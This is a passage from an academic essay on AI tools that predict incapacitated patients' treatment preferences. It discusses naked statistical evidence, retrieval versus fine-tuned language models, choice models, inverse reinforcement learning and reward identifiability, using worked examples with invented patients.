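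### Statistical evidence in court

Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about evidence like Tool A's. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the Blue Bus Company's. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily base a finding on the witness but typically refuse to base one on the market share, although the risk of error is the same.

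Enoch and colleagues explain the difference in terms of sensitivity, which is close to Nozick's third condition. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but the market share would have been the same.

The pattern also appears outside the law. Someone who knows only that their lottery ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning does not know that it has lost, even after the draw. Someone who has checked the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if, given the odds and the risk of a misprint, their chance of being wrong is also one in a million. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers, but the odds would have been the same.

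Errors also differ in whether they call for an explanation. People look for one, such as bad light, when a witness is wrong, but not when a market share of 70% misleads, because they expected it to mislead about 30% of the time. If Tool A is wrong about a patient, there is likewise nothing to explain, because she was one of the 20. But if a tool that works from her letters is wrong, someone can ask which letter it misread and perhaps correct the mistake.

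Sensitivity is not a strict requirement, however. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, a later reply to a critic, Enoch and Spectre call it a desirable feature of a belief but do not claim that knowledge always needs it. They accept Ernest Sosa's example of a man who drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes that it has reached the basement. He would still believe this if the bag had snagged, yet his belief seems perfectly good because snags are rare. A doctor who assumes that an unconscious patient with a broken hip would want pain relief is in much the same position. Insensitivity matters more when similar patients disagree, as they do about life support.

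A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants medical tools to track values is that Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should pursue sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would make a fetish of sensitivity. They instead defend the law's distrust of statistics on the ground that laws influence behaviour only if people can expect their own conduct to affect how courts treat them.

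Patients could reason in the same way. If Tool A were right 90% of the time and a tool that tracked values only 75%, many people would choose Tool A for themselves. The argument from incentives applies only weakly here, since hardly anyone lives differently to influence a treatment predictor, although people would have less reason to record their wishes if doing so could not change the answer. The stronger reasons for wanting tracking are practical. A group-based tool makes its errors on patients who differ from their group, so its average accuracy should not reassure them. Accuracy on familiar scenarios is also a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar ones, where a tool that responds to what the patient cares about has at least some relevant information to use.

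### From buses to patients

Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, brought the bus case into the debate about the PPP. "Naked" statistical evidence is evidence about a group, with nothing about the individual. In Sharadin's version, the Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the city's blue buses, and a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to its only rival. Most American courts would still not find against Blue Bus.

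The medical counterpart is a patient who has written a directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances she is now in. The hospital's ethics board overrides it because 99.94% of people with her demographic characteristics prefer such care. Nobody has proposed using a PPP like this. Sharadin uses the case to isolate what would be wrong with it, and the argument can be set out in steps:

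1. A court seems to do wrong if it finds against the company on the statistic alone, however high the percentage.
2. The hospital also seems to do wrong when it relies on its statistic.
3. The patient cannot complain that she is less likely to get the care she wants. People are sometimes mistaken about their own preferences, and the example can make the percentage high enough for the board to be the more reliable judge.
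4. She cannot complain merely that the hospital ignored her directive, if her only aim in writing it was to get the care she prefers.
5. What remains is the complaint from the bus case, that someone has drawn a morally serious conclusion about an individual from facts about a group.
6. If the complaint is the same, the diagnosis should be the same.

The conclusion is conditional. Anyone who thinks naked statistical evidence is a serious problem in court should be concerned about the PPP too.

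Step 4 is the weakest. Sharadin treats the directive as evidence of a preference, whereas Funer and Hempeler treat writing one as making a decision. A patient who signs a consent form for one operation has a legitimate, non-fetishistic complaint if the surgeon performs a different one, even one she would probably have liked better. If a directive is like a consent form, the hospital wronged the patient by overruling her decision, and the statistic is irrelevant. We could then learn little from the case about patients who left no directive, the group the PPP is meant for.

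Sharadin offers two diagnoses of the discomfort. The vindicating diagnosis is that the discomfort reveals a real violation of autonomy. Deciding for a patient from demographic figures treats her preference as a product of her age, sex and education, when she formed it for reasons and could have revised it.

The debunking diagnosis is that there is no such violation. Sharadin imagines a guest who brings wine because he knows that his host listens to National Public Radio (NPR) and that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. He need not believe the radio dictates her taste. Even if some causal link explains the correlation, causes outside people's control influence nearly everything they choose, and if such influence ruled out autonomy, almost no choice would be autonomous. The host may still be offended if he explains the wine by saying "I know you listen to NPR", because it sounds as if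 he thinks her taste is just a listening habit. He can avoid this by adding that he only wanted to bring something she would like. Sharadin does not choose between the diagnoses but is more optimistic about the debunking one.

It is a good answer to the charge of disrespect, though easier for a guest to give than for a doctor talking to a frightened family. But it does not make the guest's evidence any more sensitive to what the host prefers, since the guest would still have brought wine if the host were one of the listeners who prefer ale. Sharadin's two diagnoses concern whether a prediction insults the patient, and a prediction can avoid insulting her and still have no connection to what she values.

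Defenders of the PPP also reply that a characteristic can help predict a preference without causing it. Being born in the American Midwest might help to predict a refusal of aggressive treatment only because it goes along with a reluctance to burden others, which is harder to measure. They add that a PPP would use every available predictor, and that families could weigh its output against what they know unless the hospital made the prediction binding. Finally, a court needs strong evidence to overcome the presumption that a defendant is not liable, but there may be no presumption to overcome when it is unclear which treatment is medically better and nobody knows what the patient wanted. The prediction rests most heavily on statistics alone when a patient has no relatives and no recorded wishes, and the alternative for that patient may be a guess.

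These replies make a reasonable case for using the PPP when there is nothing better. They do not show that it tracks values, since adding predictors may only make the group smaller. Some predictors do carry information about values, however. The proposed survey asks about attitudes to death and general goals, and a respondent who cared less about independence would have answered those questions differently, which might have changed the prediction. A PPP that had such answers from the patient herself would be partly sensitive to her values, while one that had only her age, sex and region would not. (Whether a predictor may use characteristics that the patient would not accept as reasons is a separate dispute, about endorsement.)

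### Right by chance

The P4 was meant to avoid relying on statistics about other people, but its predictions may be right for reasons that have little to do with the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that respecting autonomy depends on how a decision is made as well as on the outcome, and that the outcome "could be accurate by pure chance". They worry that even after developers fine-tune a language model on a patient's text, it could revert to the most common view in its original training data and express that view in the patient's own phrasing.

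If, over thousands of cases, a tool is right about far more patients than it would be by always giving the most common answer, it is not merely lucky. But a tool can be reliable across a group and still be right about one member for reasons that have nothing to do with her. Tool A is right about all 80 refusers, but it would have given each of them the same answer if they had wanted the opposite. Nozick's third condition excludes this kind of success.

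Starke and Jox cite evidence that language models sometimes take opposite positions depending on a question's wording, and observe that nobody would rely on a human surrogate who did so. Such a tool resembles Harman's newspaper reader, because it may answer the doctor's question correctly but would have given the wrong answer if the doctor had phrased the question differently. The evidence concerns models available by early 2024, so it gives a reason to test current models for consistency but does not establish that they lack it. Starke and Jox also claim that only another autonomous agent can fully respect autonomy, which would count against even a tool that tracked values perfectly.

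### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the trouble with the P4 cannot be fixed by better data. She holds that a P4 has two aims. It should be accurate, and it should be justified, meaning that its answer rests on the patient's own expressed beliefs, values and commitments. Her argument starts from the patient's digital footprint, the emails, posts and other traces on which developers would train the model:

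- Either the footprint contains relevant individual data or it does not.
- If it does, people can examine the data directly, so the P4 is unnecessary.
- If it does not, the P4 fills the gap with patterns its underlying model learned from other people's text, so it is unhelpful even when it happens to be right.

Marchegiani illustrates this with a woman left unconscious and brain-damaged by a car crash, who would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but its prediction would omit when she made the remark, whom she told, and the long, thoughtful conversation around it. In another version, she had written nothing relevant, and the P4 would produce an equally confident answer with no basis in her own views.

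A third version, which Marchegiani considers the most realistic, involves conflicting evidence. For most of her life the woman belonged to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often repeated its teaching. Recently she confided doubts to a friend, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Marchegiani expects a P4 to favour the old view because it appears more often in the training text. This is an inference from how fine-tuning works, not an experimental result, and developers might reduce the problem by including dates and recipients in the training text. Still, the example shows why frequency is a poor guide to values. The woman would have said the same things to her family whether or not she still believed them, so even many such statements are little evidence of her current view.

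Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead of the P4. It would use vector search, which converts each passage and the doctor's question into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It would quote the passages closest in meaning to the question, with their dates, contexts and links to the originals, and sort them by whether they support or oppose treatment. The family and clinicians would then interpret the passages.

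The retriever is more transparent than a fine-tuned model. According to Marchegiani, no one can currently trace a fine-tuned model's answer reliably to particular messages, whereas anyone can read a retrieved message. The family can therefore see when the evidence conflicts. She accepts that this leaves them with a harder decision than a single prediction would, but thinks a false appearance of certainty would be worse. She also accepts that the retriever is a greater threat to privacy. In her example, it would show the woman's religious doubts to the relatives she had hidden them from. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

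### Inferring a decision from values

Many patients will have written a lot about what matters to them but nothing about the decision at hand. Suppose that Ruth, an invented patient, had sent three relevant messages. After a minor throat operation, she told a friend that two days without speaking had been miserable, but that she was back at choir on Sunday and would do it again. When a stroke took away her sister's speech, she wrote that she could not live like that. She also told a former pupil that she could put up with almost anything that had an end date. None of the messages mentions pneumonia or a ventilator. Together they suggest that she would accept a few days on a ventilator, although "no machines" still counts against it.

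Marchegiani's relevant data include reflections on risk and discussions of religious or cultural values that shape medical choices, so she could count Ruth's messages as relevant and conclude that a P4 is unnecessary. Her two alternatives do cover every possibility, but the existence of relevant data doesn't always make a P4 unnecessary. It does when the patient has stated the decision, because reading the statement is then enough. Reading Ruth's messages reveals what she minded and what she would put up with, but someone still has to work out what follows for a ventilator.

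Marchegiani would presumably leave that work to the family and clinicians, as she does when the evidence conflicts. They may do it well. The small 1997 study, in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient talk about values, gives this some support, and Ruth's surrogate knows things that Ruth never wrote down. But surrogates are often wrong, and Marchegiani reports no test of whether a model's inference would help them. Whether the inferring tool is unnecessary therefore depends on how well people manage without it, which the dilemma does not show.

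The retriever also makes inferences, because it decides whether the patient's words count as evidence for or against treatment. Marchegiani's sample output lists an email containing the words "My faith is a big part of who I am" as evidence that the patient may have wanted continued treatment. The email does not mention treatment, so the system has to assume something about what her faith requires. It lists her registration as an organ donor among the signs that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, although plenty of donors would want doctors to do everything possible to save them first. A search for passages about ventilators might also rank "no machines" first and miss the message about choir on Sunday.

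Marchegiani could object that a model which infers a decision is only relying on population patterns. Any inference from Ruth's messages needs general knowledge, for example that patients often come off a ventilator within days and that "an end date" can refer to an illness. A human surrogate needs the same knowledge. This knowledge becomes a problem when it determines the prediction by itself, for example if the model would have predicted "accept" whatever Ruth had written because it had learned that most people with her prognosis accept ventilation.

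The conditions for tracking suggest a test for it. A tester could replace the message about the throat operation with one in which Ruth says she would rather have died than keep the tube in for another hour. A model that was using her messages to reach its answer should then predict refusal, or at least become much less confident that she would accept. After restoring the original message, the tester could change details that should not matter, such as her postcode or the wording of the question, and the prediction should stay the same. The test does not require tracing the answer to a particular piece of training text. It is laborious for a fine-tuned P4, because each change means training the model again, but easy for a model that reads the messages as part of its input.

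Such a model could also work with the retriever. Marchegiani's complaint that dates and contexts disappear applies to fine-tuning, not to a model that reads dated messages. She objects that years of messages would not fit into a model's input, but her own retriever could select the relevant ones. The model could then propose an inference and quote the messages that support it, much as Earp and colleagues hope a future P4 will. Ruth's surrogate could read the message about the throat operation and decide whether it applies to a ventilator. The quotation would not prove that the model had relied on that message, since a model could settle on a common answer and then find remarks to support it. The test of changing the messages would therefore still be necessary.

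Even a model that passed the test could draw the wrong conclusion from Ruth's words. She wrote that she could put up with *almost* anything that had an end date, and the tube in her windpipe might be the exception she had in mind.

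## How machines learn what a person prefers

Whether a tube in the windpipe is an exception to "almost anything" depends on how much Ruth minds it compared with what she would gain from it. Economists have a standard way of putting such comparisons into numbers, which chatbot developers have adopted. It does more than record a person's past answers, because it uses them to estimate preferences among options the person never considered.

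### The choice model

A choice model uses a utility function to estimate how likely a person is to choose each option. To calculate an option's utility, an analyst lists the features that might matter, such as years of life, gives each a weight, multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results. The difference between two utilities then gives the probability that the person chooses option A over option B:

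P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Here exp(x) is the constant e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. It rises towards 1 as A's utility increases relative to the other option's, but never reaches 1, because people sometimes pick the option with the lower utility. They may have made a mistake, or they may care about a feature the analyst left out.

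For Ruth, two features will do: years of life, with an invented weight of 0.5 per year, and lasting dependence on others, with a weight of −4. Suppose that the ventilator would give her six more years, and that without it she would live for half a year without becoming dependent. If the chance of lasting dependence after treatment is 40%, the calculation runs as follows:

- U(ventilator) = 0.5 × 6 − 4 × 0.40 = 1.4
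- U(refusal) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- The difference is 1.15, so the probability that she accepts is about 0.76.

If Ruth's condition worsens and the chance of dependence rises to 95%, the utility of the ventilator falls to −0.8. The difference becomes −1.05, and the probability that she accepts drops to about 0.26. The weights are the same in both cases, but the predicted choice reverses when the chance of dependence passes 69%, which a list of her past answers could not predict.

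The two weights imply that lasting dependence is as bad for Ruth as losing eight years of life, but they don't show why. Two women could both have a weight of −4 for dependence, one because she dreads burdening her family and the other because she dreads being washed by strangers. The model would treat them alike unless someone added a feature for who provides the care. It also assumes that a 40% chance of dependence is exactly 40% as bad as certain dependence, which is wrong for anyone who fears a small chance of disaster out of proportion to its probability.

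### Estimating the weights

Few people could put a number on how much dependence matters to them, so researchers estimate these weights from a discrete-choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few features. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) starts from such an experiment on kidney transplants. Each patient made six choices between two kidneys that differed in how long they would work normally, how long they would work poorly and how long the patient would have to wait.

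A program then searches for the weights that make people's answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If Ruth had accepted the ventilator in the 40% scenario and refused it in the 95% one, weights of 0.5 and −4 would give those answers a probability of 0.76 × 0.74, or 0.56. If dependence had a weight of only −1, the probability would be 0.13, so −4 fits her answers better.

Doubling both weights, to 1 and −8, improves the fit further, to 0.81. Larger weights make choices more predictable, and Ruth's two answers fit the model perfectly, so they give no evidence that she is ever inconsistent. Without a limit, the program would keep raising the weights until it predicted every choice with near certainty. To prevent this, analysts ask more questions and penalise large weights, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) do in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

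### Help from other people's answers

Six answers are still little data for estimating three weights. The kidney experiment used a mixed logit model, which assumes that weights vary between patients and estimates how they are spread across the group. A patient's own answers show roughly where she falls in that spread. The fewer answers she gives, the closer the model's estimate for her stays to the group average.

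An early design for a medical version filled gaps in a patient's profile more crudely. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) sketches a web service, Caredecider, that would learn a patient's utility function from questions she answered in advance. Where her profile gave no answer, the service would use the preferences of similar patients. In one example, a patient described herself as strongly religious, and 97% of the other strongly religious patients in the database wanted life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances, so the service inferred that she did too.

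Chatbot developers use the same logistic formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and a program learns to give each reply a reward, which corresponds to the utility. The standard method fits a single reward function for everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use many people's comparisons to train a neural network that scores each reply on a small number of shared features, and they give each user their own weights for those features. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need estimating, which takes 10 to 20 comparisons. The program picks each comparison to reduce uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. If Ruth's earlier choices had shown how she valued extra years but not how she regarded dependence, the next comparison would be about dependence.

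Ruth's answers determine only how much weight she gives to a set of shared features that come from other people. If none of those features distinguishes a few days on a machine from a lifetime on one, her answers can't add that distinction.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* how to measure what the personal part contributes. They write each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation. Setting the deviation to zero gives the prediction the model would make for anybody, and comparing that with the full prediction shows what knowledge of the individual has added. They also allow negative weights, so a single feature can represent one person liking what another dislikes, which a rival method limited to positive weights cannot do.

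Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial differences between users, and their method recovered those differences. On two real collections of opinions about chatbot replies, personalisation made no reliable difference to accuracy. A shortage of data may explain this, since half the users in one collection, PRISM, had 15 or fewer comparisons in the test set. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers inserted an artificial preference into PRISM, so there was enough data to find a strong signal, but the method could still have missed weaker preferences or ones that don't take the form of weights on these features. Shenfeld and colleagues, using a different method, report that personalisation did help on PRISM, so the question remains open. People may also differ more about life support than about chatbot replies.

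### Inferring a goal from a course of action

Much of what people care about shows in what they do over weeks or years rather than in their answers to survey questions. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a goal from such behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and a system tries actions until it finds a sequence that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and searches for a reward that would make it reasonable.

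Daniel, the hypothetical dialysis patient, hates needles. The nurses at the clinic would insert them for him, but he attends six training sessions to practise doing it himself so that he can use the home machine. Each session on its own looks like a preference for pain, but the sessions make sense once an observer considers that they lead to treatment at home, where he can look after his brother.

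To draw that conclusion, a program needs a set of candidate goals, a model of what each action leads to, and an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. A common choice for the last is the logistic formula again, applied to an action's long-run value and not just its immediate effect. Suppose someone who mainly wanted comfort would have a 0.3 probability of attending each session, and someone who mainly wanted to be at home would have a 0.9 probability. Attending all six sessions is then 3⁶, or 729, times as probable for the person who wants to be at home. From that goal, the program could predict that Daniel would turn down a gentler treatment that kept him in hospital, although he has never faced that choice.

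The figure of 729 overstates the evidence because it treats the sessions as independent. If Daniel's wife drove him to all six, his attendance may show only that he wanted to avoid arguments with her. The program could not infer this goal unless someone had included it among the candidates, and even then more sessions of the same kind could not decide between the two explanations. The inference also depends on what Daniel believed. If he thought home dialysis would cure him, he attended the sessions in pursuit of a cure.

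Health records contain series of actions like these, such as appointments kept and prescriptions left uncollected. They rarely contain a series of decisions about life support, so the method would have to infer Ruth's goals from other parts of her life, such as how soon she went back to choir after her throat operation, and apply them to life support.

### Personalising a language model

Ruth never took part in a choice experiment, but she did leave messages. A language model can use them in three ways.

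Fine-tuning builds information about a person into the model. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word more probable. Fine-tuning continues this training on Ruth's messages. It again uses maximum likelihood, but fits the model to her words rather than her choices. Developers can adjust the whole model or train only a small add-on for each user, as in several methods that *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reviews.

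*Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that fine-tuning can overfit when a user has left little text, so that the model learns accidents of the sample as if they were rules. Ruth's catchphrase could easily become such a rule. Starke and Jox had the opposite worry, that the model would fall back on the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control this by choosing how much of the model to adjust and how many times to train it on the patient's text. But the settings that make the model follow Ruth's text more closely also make overfitting more likely, and nobody knows in advance which settings will balance the two risks.

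Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and put the material in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study that did this with transcripts of two-hour interviews, about 6,500 words per person, and had the model answer surveys as each person would. The model's accuracy was 0.83 relative to how consistently people gave the same answers over two weeks, but a model given only demographic facts reached 0.74. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from patterns shared by people with similar demographics.

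The information a machine is given about a patient's preferences can be as short as a sentence. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment that added a single statement to a clinical case, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", and included a control version with no stated preference.

Another possibility is to have a model write the description. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found that existing methods often produce generic descriptions. Their method repeatedly revises the description and checks it against several samples of the person's writing. They tested it on preferences about how to write emails and summaries, but the check would be useful in medicine too. For example, the description "dislikes medical intervention" would fit Ruth's catchphrase but not her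 message about the throat operation.

Retrieval keeps the whole archive outside the model and copies into the prompt only the passages that seem relevant to the question. Marchegiani's proposed tool works this way, but leaves the interpretation to people. A plain search may just turn up Ruth's catchphrase. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) studies how to train the search to favour passages that lead to better answers. This training needs questions with known answers, which nobody has for Ruth, so the search would have to learn from other people's cases which kinds of passages tend to help.

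| Method | What it stores | What it generalises | What comes from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Changed parameters, from which nobody can reliably read off a message | Her turns of phrase and possibly the attitudes behind them | Whatever her text did not cover |
| Material in the prompt | Her own words, outside the model | Nothing in advance; the model draws inferences afresh for each question | The general knowledge that interprets her words and fills the gaps |
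| Retrieval | Her whole archive, in searchable form | Nothing in advance; the model draws inferences from the passages found | The same general knowledge, and the sense of which passages are relevant |

All three methods can therefore produce an answer that owes little to Ruth.

### From text to treatment choices

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* (2024), Sharadin questions whether language models are suited to predicting patients' preferences. Earp and colleagues had reasoned that the main function of these models is prediction, so with good enough data they should be able to predict medical preferences. Sharadin replies that models of the atmosphere are also built for prediction, but no one would expect them to predict medical preferences, whatever data they received. Skill at one kind of prediction need not carry over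 to another, and more data does not always help. Language models learn to predict the next word, and it isn't obvious that this prepares them to predict whether someone would accept a ventilator.

Unlike weather data, patients' letters often contain information about what they want, and a model that has learned what bothers Ruth will predict her sentences better. But the model can also improve by learning her greetings, punctuation and favourite phrases, which take up far more of her messages than her thoughts on dependence do. Success at imitating her prose is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning has captured anything relevant to the decision.

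Some recent evidence supports the objection. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. Their predictions often stayed near the middle for people with unusually high or low scores, for whom individual evidence should matter most. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, so current ones may do better.

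Other researchers have trained models directly on people's answers and decisions. *Synthetic Personalities* cites other work that fine-tunes models on large collections of survey responses, so that they learn to predict people's answers and not only prose. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, fine-tuned models on a small set of human decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models came closer to the choices people made and expressed indecision more often, though they still did not match human uncertainty. Such training partly answers the complaint about next-word prediction, but the kidney models learned what people in general would choose for strangers, not what a particular patient would choose for herself.

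Cheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict a patient's choices without extra training. They put up to five of the patient's earlier kidney choices in the prompt and had the model predict another. With all five, it was right 80% of the time. But the patients were synthetic. The researchers had generated them from a mixed logit model, so each one weighed the three features according to that model's formula. Real patients may choose less consistently, so the result shows only that a language model can pick up a pattern when there is one.

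A development team at the National University of Singapore now builds its P4 around decisions. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the tool uses structured scenarios to learn how a person's priorities, such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others, shift with context. This method is much closer to a choice experiment than to a search through old emails. It avoids most of Sharadin's objection, but only for patients who use the tool before they lose capacity.

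A question's wording can also change a language model's answer, and Sharadin points out that fine-tuning can change which wordings work. Earp and colleagues suggest, among other techniques, asking the question in many wordings and combining the answers. This should remove accidental variation, but it would not remove a bias that appears with every wording, such as a tendency to give the majority view. Earp and colleagues accept that experiments are needed to find out how well a P4 can perform.

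### Which inputs to use, and how much they should count

Even a model that predicts well has to start from some facts about the patient, and people can disagree about which ones it should use. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man with advanced throat cancer who can no longer speak and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether to conclude that Mr T would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck).

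The case raises what Sharadin calls the scope problem, which is how to decide in a principled way what information a predictor may use. He would exclude preferences that rest on plainly false beliefs about worth. For example, someone who has suffered years of abuse might refuse pain relief because she believes she deserves to suffer. He would also exclude facts peripheral to who the patient is. Even if preferring American football to basketball predicted choices about life support, most people would not want a decision about their death to depend on it, although they may accept the use of their religion.

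The weight problem is how much each permitted input should count. One doctor might think that Mr T's religion should count for twice as much as his ethnicity, and another the reverse. Since reasonable people will disagree about scope and weight, hospitals will face several equally defensible predictors that give conflicting answers. This is the multiple reasonable models problem. Sharadin raised all three problems against population-level predictors, but in his later paper he argues that a P4 makes the scope and multiple models problems worse. Developers must decide which emails and social media posts to include, and the original P4 proposal mentions at least five ways to build the system.

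A fitted choice model estimates its weights from people's answers, so nobody has to decide that religion counts for 0.6 and ethnicity for 0.3. Research on a related problem suggests that demographic facts would get little weight if better information were available. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies that predicted how patients would rate matters such as pain, mobility or satisfaction after treatment or another medical event. In studies that ranked the inputs, patients' own earlier ratings came first or second. Apart from race in one study of financial strain, no measure of ethnicity or social position reached the top five. However, rating one's health is different from choosing a treatment. Estimated weights also show only what predicts a preference, so Sharadin could accept them all and still ask whether a doctor should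 rely on them.

How much data a P4 should use is also partly an empirical question. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), which concerns choices between home heating systems, models predicted best on average when they had only a person's earlier answers in the same survey. Additional text about the person made most of them less accurate. If this held for treatment choices, it would be best to use a narrow range of data, and there would be less to disagree about. For any remaining disagreement, Earp and colleagues propose that patients say in advance which kinds of data a P4 may use. That seems right where it is possible, since the patient's choice of data has an authority that an ethicist's lacks, but neither Mr T nor Ruth made such a choice.

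When models conflict, Sharadin proposes giving equal weight to all the reasonable ones and treating each verdict as independent evidence. But the verdicts are seldom independent. Suppose that two models each give Ruth a probability of 0.76 of accepting the ventilator. Someone who started at even odds and treated the two verdicts as independent would arrive at 0.91. If both models use the same language model and the same messages, however, the second adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay close to 0.76.

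Averaging can also hide what the models disagree about. The model at the start of this section had no feature for the tube itself. An equally reasonable model might include one, with a weight of −5 for any time with a tube in the throat, however short. At a 40% chance of dependence, this lowers the probability that Ruth accepts from 0.76 to 0.02. The average, 0.39, matches neither prediction and gives her surrogate nothing to check. It would be more useful for the surrogate to know that the models disagree about the tube, because she could then reread what Ruth wrote after her throat operation with that in mind.

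## What choices and statements leave undetermined

Rereading Ruth's letters would not settle whether the tube matters unless they contain something that one model predicts and the other does not, and they may not, however many she wrote. A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine its value. More answers of the same kind will help an analyst who merely has too few, but they cannot separate two accounts of what Ruth valued if both predict exactly the same answers.

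### Different goals, same conduct

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has always had the problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which an observed way of behaving is optimal. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every action is then equally good.

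Some of the differences within the set are harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which choice is best. A less obvious change, called potential shaping, moves reward from one step of a plan to another. Suppose that Daniel, the invented dialysis patient, gains 10 from living at home with his machine, and that each of the six training sessions with needles costs him 1. Completing the course gives him 10 − 6 = 4, and quitting after three sessions gives him −3. Now assign every situation a number, Φ, and add the change in Φ to the reward for each step (ignoring the usual discount on later rewards):

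new reward = old reward + Φ(after) − Φ(before)

Let Φ be twice the number of sessions Daniel has attended so far, and 0 once he has gone home or quit. Each session is now worth −1 + 2 = 1, going home is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and quitting after three sessions is worth −6. The totals are still 6 − 2 = 4 for the whole course and 3 − 6 = −3 for quitting, so he would make the same choices, even though the new function describes a man who enjoys needles and dislikes going home.

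If people use the function only to predict Daniel's choices, a defender of preferences could again fairly ask why a doctor should care. But it would be a mistake to tell his wife, based on one entry in the function, that he likes the training.

Other ambiguities can change a patient's treatment. Suppose two women both accept a ventilator that offers a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of lasting dependence. Refusing is worth 0 to each of them. One values recovery at 10 and dependence at −10, so the ventilator is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 to her. The other values recovery at 3 and dependence at 0.5, so it is also worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 to her. At these odds they would always make the same choice. If the chance of dependence rises to 95%, the ventilator is worth −9 to the first woman and about 0.6 to the second, and only the second should have it.

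### What each kind of evidence can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each common source of data would leave undetermined even with unlimited data. They proved that the problem in the case of the two women is general. If a system learns a reward from behaviour under one set of odds, that behaviour may place no constraint on what the reward implies under different odds. A tool that learned from Ruth's routine medical choices would have this problem if it then had to decide about intensive care.

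Seeing a patient choose under several sets of odds helps to identify what the patient values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that behaviour in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity if the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Discrete-choice experiments deliberately vary the odds, which is one reason to prefer them to a patient's records.

Direct comparisons between outcomes leave a different gap. As Skalse and colleagues point out, even perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only an order, which is not enough for decisions under risk. Suppose Ruth says that recovery is better than dying of pneumonia, and that dying is better than lasting dependence. On a scale where recovery is 1 and dependence is 0, a ventilator with a 60% chance of recovery and a 40% chance of dependence is worth 0.6. She should accept it if dying is worth 0.3 to her and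 refuse it if dying is worth 0.9, but her ranking is the same in both cases. To find out where dying falls on the scale, someone would have to ask her about gambles, such as what chance of recovery would make the ventilator worth trying.

Inconsistent comparisons can reveal more than consistent ones. If people change their answers more often when two options are close in value, how often they change them shows how close the options are. This is why the logistic formula in a choice model can recover the strength of preferences as well as their order. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on people making errors in exactly the way the formula assumes, and they doubt that real people do.

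Combining sources reduces the ambiguity when they leave different things undetermined. Ruth's ranking and her answers about gambles would together narrow down her values more than either would alone. But Skalse and colleagues add that most sources seem to leave much the same things undetermined if they all come from one environment.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

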